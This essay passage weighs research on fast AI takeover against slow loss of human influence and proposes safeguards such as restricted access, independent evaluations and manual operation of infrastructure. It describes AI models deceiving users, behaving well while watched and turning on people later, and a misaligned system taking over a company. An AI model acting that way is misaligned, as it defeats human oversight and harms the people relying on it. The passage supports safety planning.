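Fast takeover gives researchers clearer problems than slow erosion does. A team can train a small model to deceive its users, then see whether a second team finds the deception without being told the details. Takeover also involves fewer people, so a change of policy at one company or a treaty between two governments could remove much of the risk. Slow erosion has no comparable remedy yet, as Kulveit and colleagues admit.

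A clear problem isn't necessarily an important one, though. The second team may learn to catch deception in small models and still miss it in a superintelligence. Researchers can measure how many deceptive models they catch, but they can't yet measure how much catching them lowers the probability of a takeover. Tractability in the formula refers to this probability, so a long list of publishable experiments is only indirect evidence that *k* is high.

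Slow futures can also be studied through specific projects, such as the week-long trials without AI suppliers and the studies of officials' deference to AI described earlier. These would take years and need the cooperation of public bodies, so they are harder to arrange than an experiment on a company's own computers, but they are much more specific than the phrase "loss of human influence" suggests.

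Progress in AI could change which problems people should work on. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. If that continues, AI will do more of the well-defined experiments on deception and monitoring. Human researchers would then be most useful for deciding what to test and for studying institutions, even if fast takeover remained the greater danger.

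### Work that helps in both kinds of future

Some work has value whichever future is more likely, which makes the exact probabilities less important. Sarma and colleagues argue that planning for difficult scenarios often yields tools that also help in easier ones. Several measures fit that description:

- *Restricted access*. A city can let an AI system prepare payments without letting it send them. A hostile system then couldn't empty the city's accounts, and some employees would still know how the payments work.
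- *Independent tests*. Sarma and colleagues want evaluators outside the AI companies to keep some test questions secret and to track performance on real work. Such evaluators could look for dangerous abilities in new models and also tell a welfare agency whether another supplier's model would do its job.
- *Records of automated research*. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies measure in a standard way how much of their research AI does. Governments would get earlier warning of a fast takeoff, and they would learn how people's role changes in the first workplaces that AI transforms.
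- *Manual operation*. An electricity company whose staff can run the grid without AI for a week could disconnect a misbehaving system. It could also refuse a supplier's demand for a higher price.

Some people go further and argue that human recklessness and poor judgement contribute to most AI risks, so correcting these failings would make separate work on superintelligence unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter. A careful engineer could still release a dangerous model because nobody had worked out what a deceptive model looks like.

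Other measures, such as limits on access to powerful models, reduce one danger but worsen another. A treaty between the United States and China could prevent a reckless race but also give the two governments lasting control over the technology. Researchers who propose such measures could reduce this tradeoff by specifying who may end them and after how long.

### What should change people's minds

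Sarma and colleagues say planners would have to revise scenarios with long timelines if they saw AI complete several-week software projects without human help, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either would strengthen the case for concentrating on takeover. The case would be stronger still if research sped up while a company's supply of chips stayed the same, because that would answer the objection about experiments.

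By contrast, slower futures would look more likely, and fast takeoff much less likely, if test scores kept rising until 2029 and AI companies used AI for most of their coding, but new discoveries in AI research still came no faster per chip. Failure on Epoch's tasks across several generations of models would also be stronger evidence than the failures so far, which come from two rounds of tests a month apart.

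Good behaviour by AI systems is harder to interpret. One commenter on the consultant's essay thought AI had turned out better aligned than people expected, with few ill effects so far apart from some extra cybercrime. That should lower estimates of how often training produces hostile goals. But Bostrom's treacherous turn predicts that a dangerous system would also behave well, so tests of what models do when they believe nobody is watching would be more informative than a year without serious incidents.

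People who favour work on slow erosion should also say what would reassure them. They should worry less if several large agencies changed their AI suppliers within a year at a bearable cost, or if workers won rules on AI that lasted after employers no longer needed those workers. They should worry more if officials overruled AI less and less often while its error rate stayed the same. If both rates fell, the evidence would be ambiguous, because officials have less reason to overrule a system that makes fewer mistakes.

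AI companies may be the best place to look for early signs of both dangers. Their employees already supervise AI that writes code and runs experiments. If those employees approve nearly all of its work because they can't follow it, people have gradually lost influence over an important institution, and a sudden takeover by a misaligned system inside it becomes much easier. Companies could check for this by planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many their staff catch.
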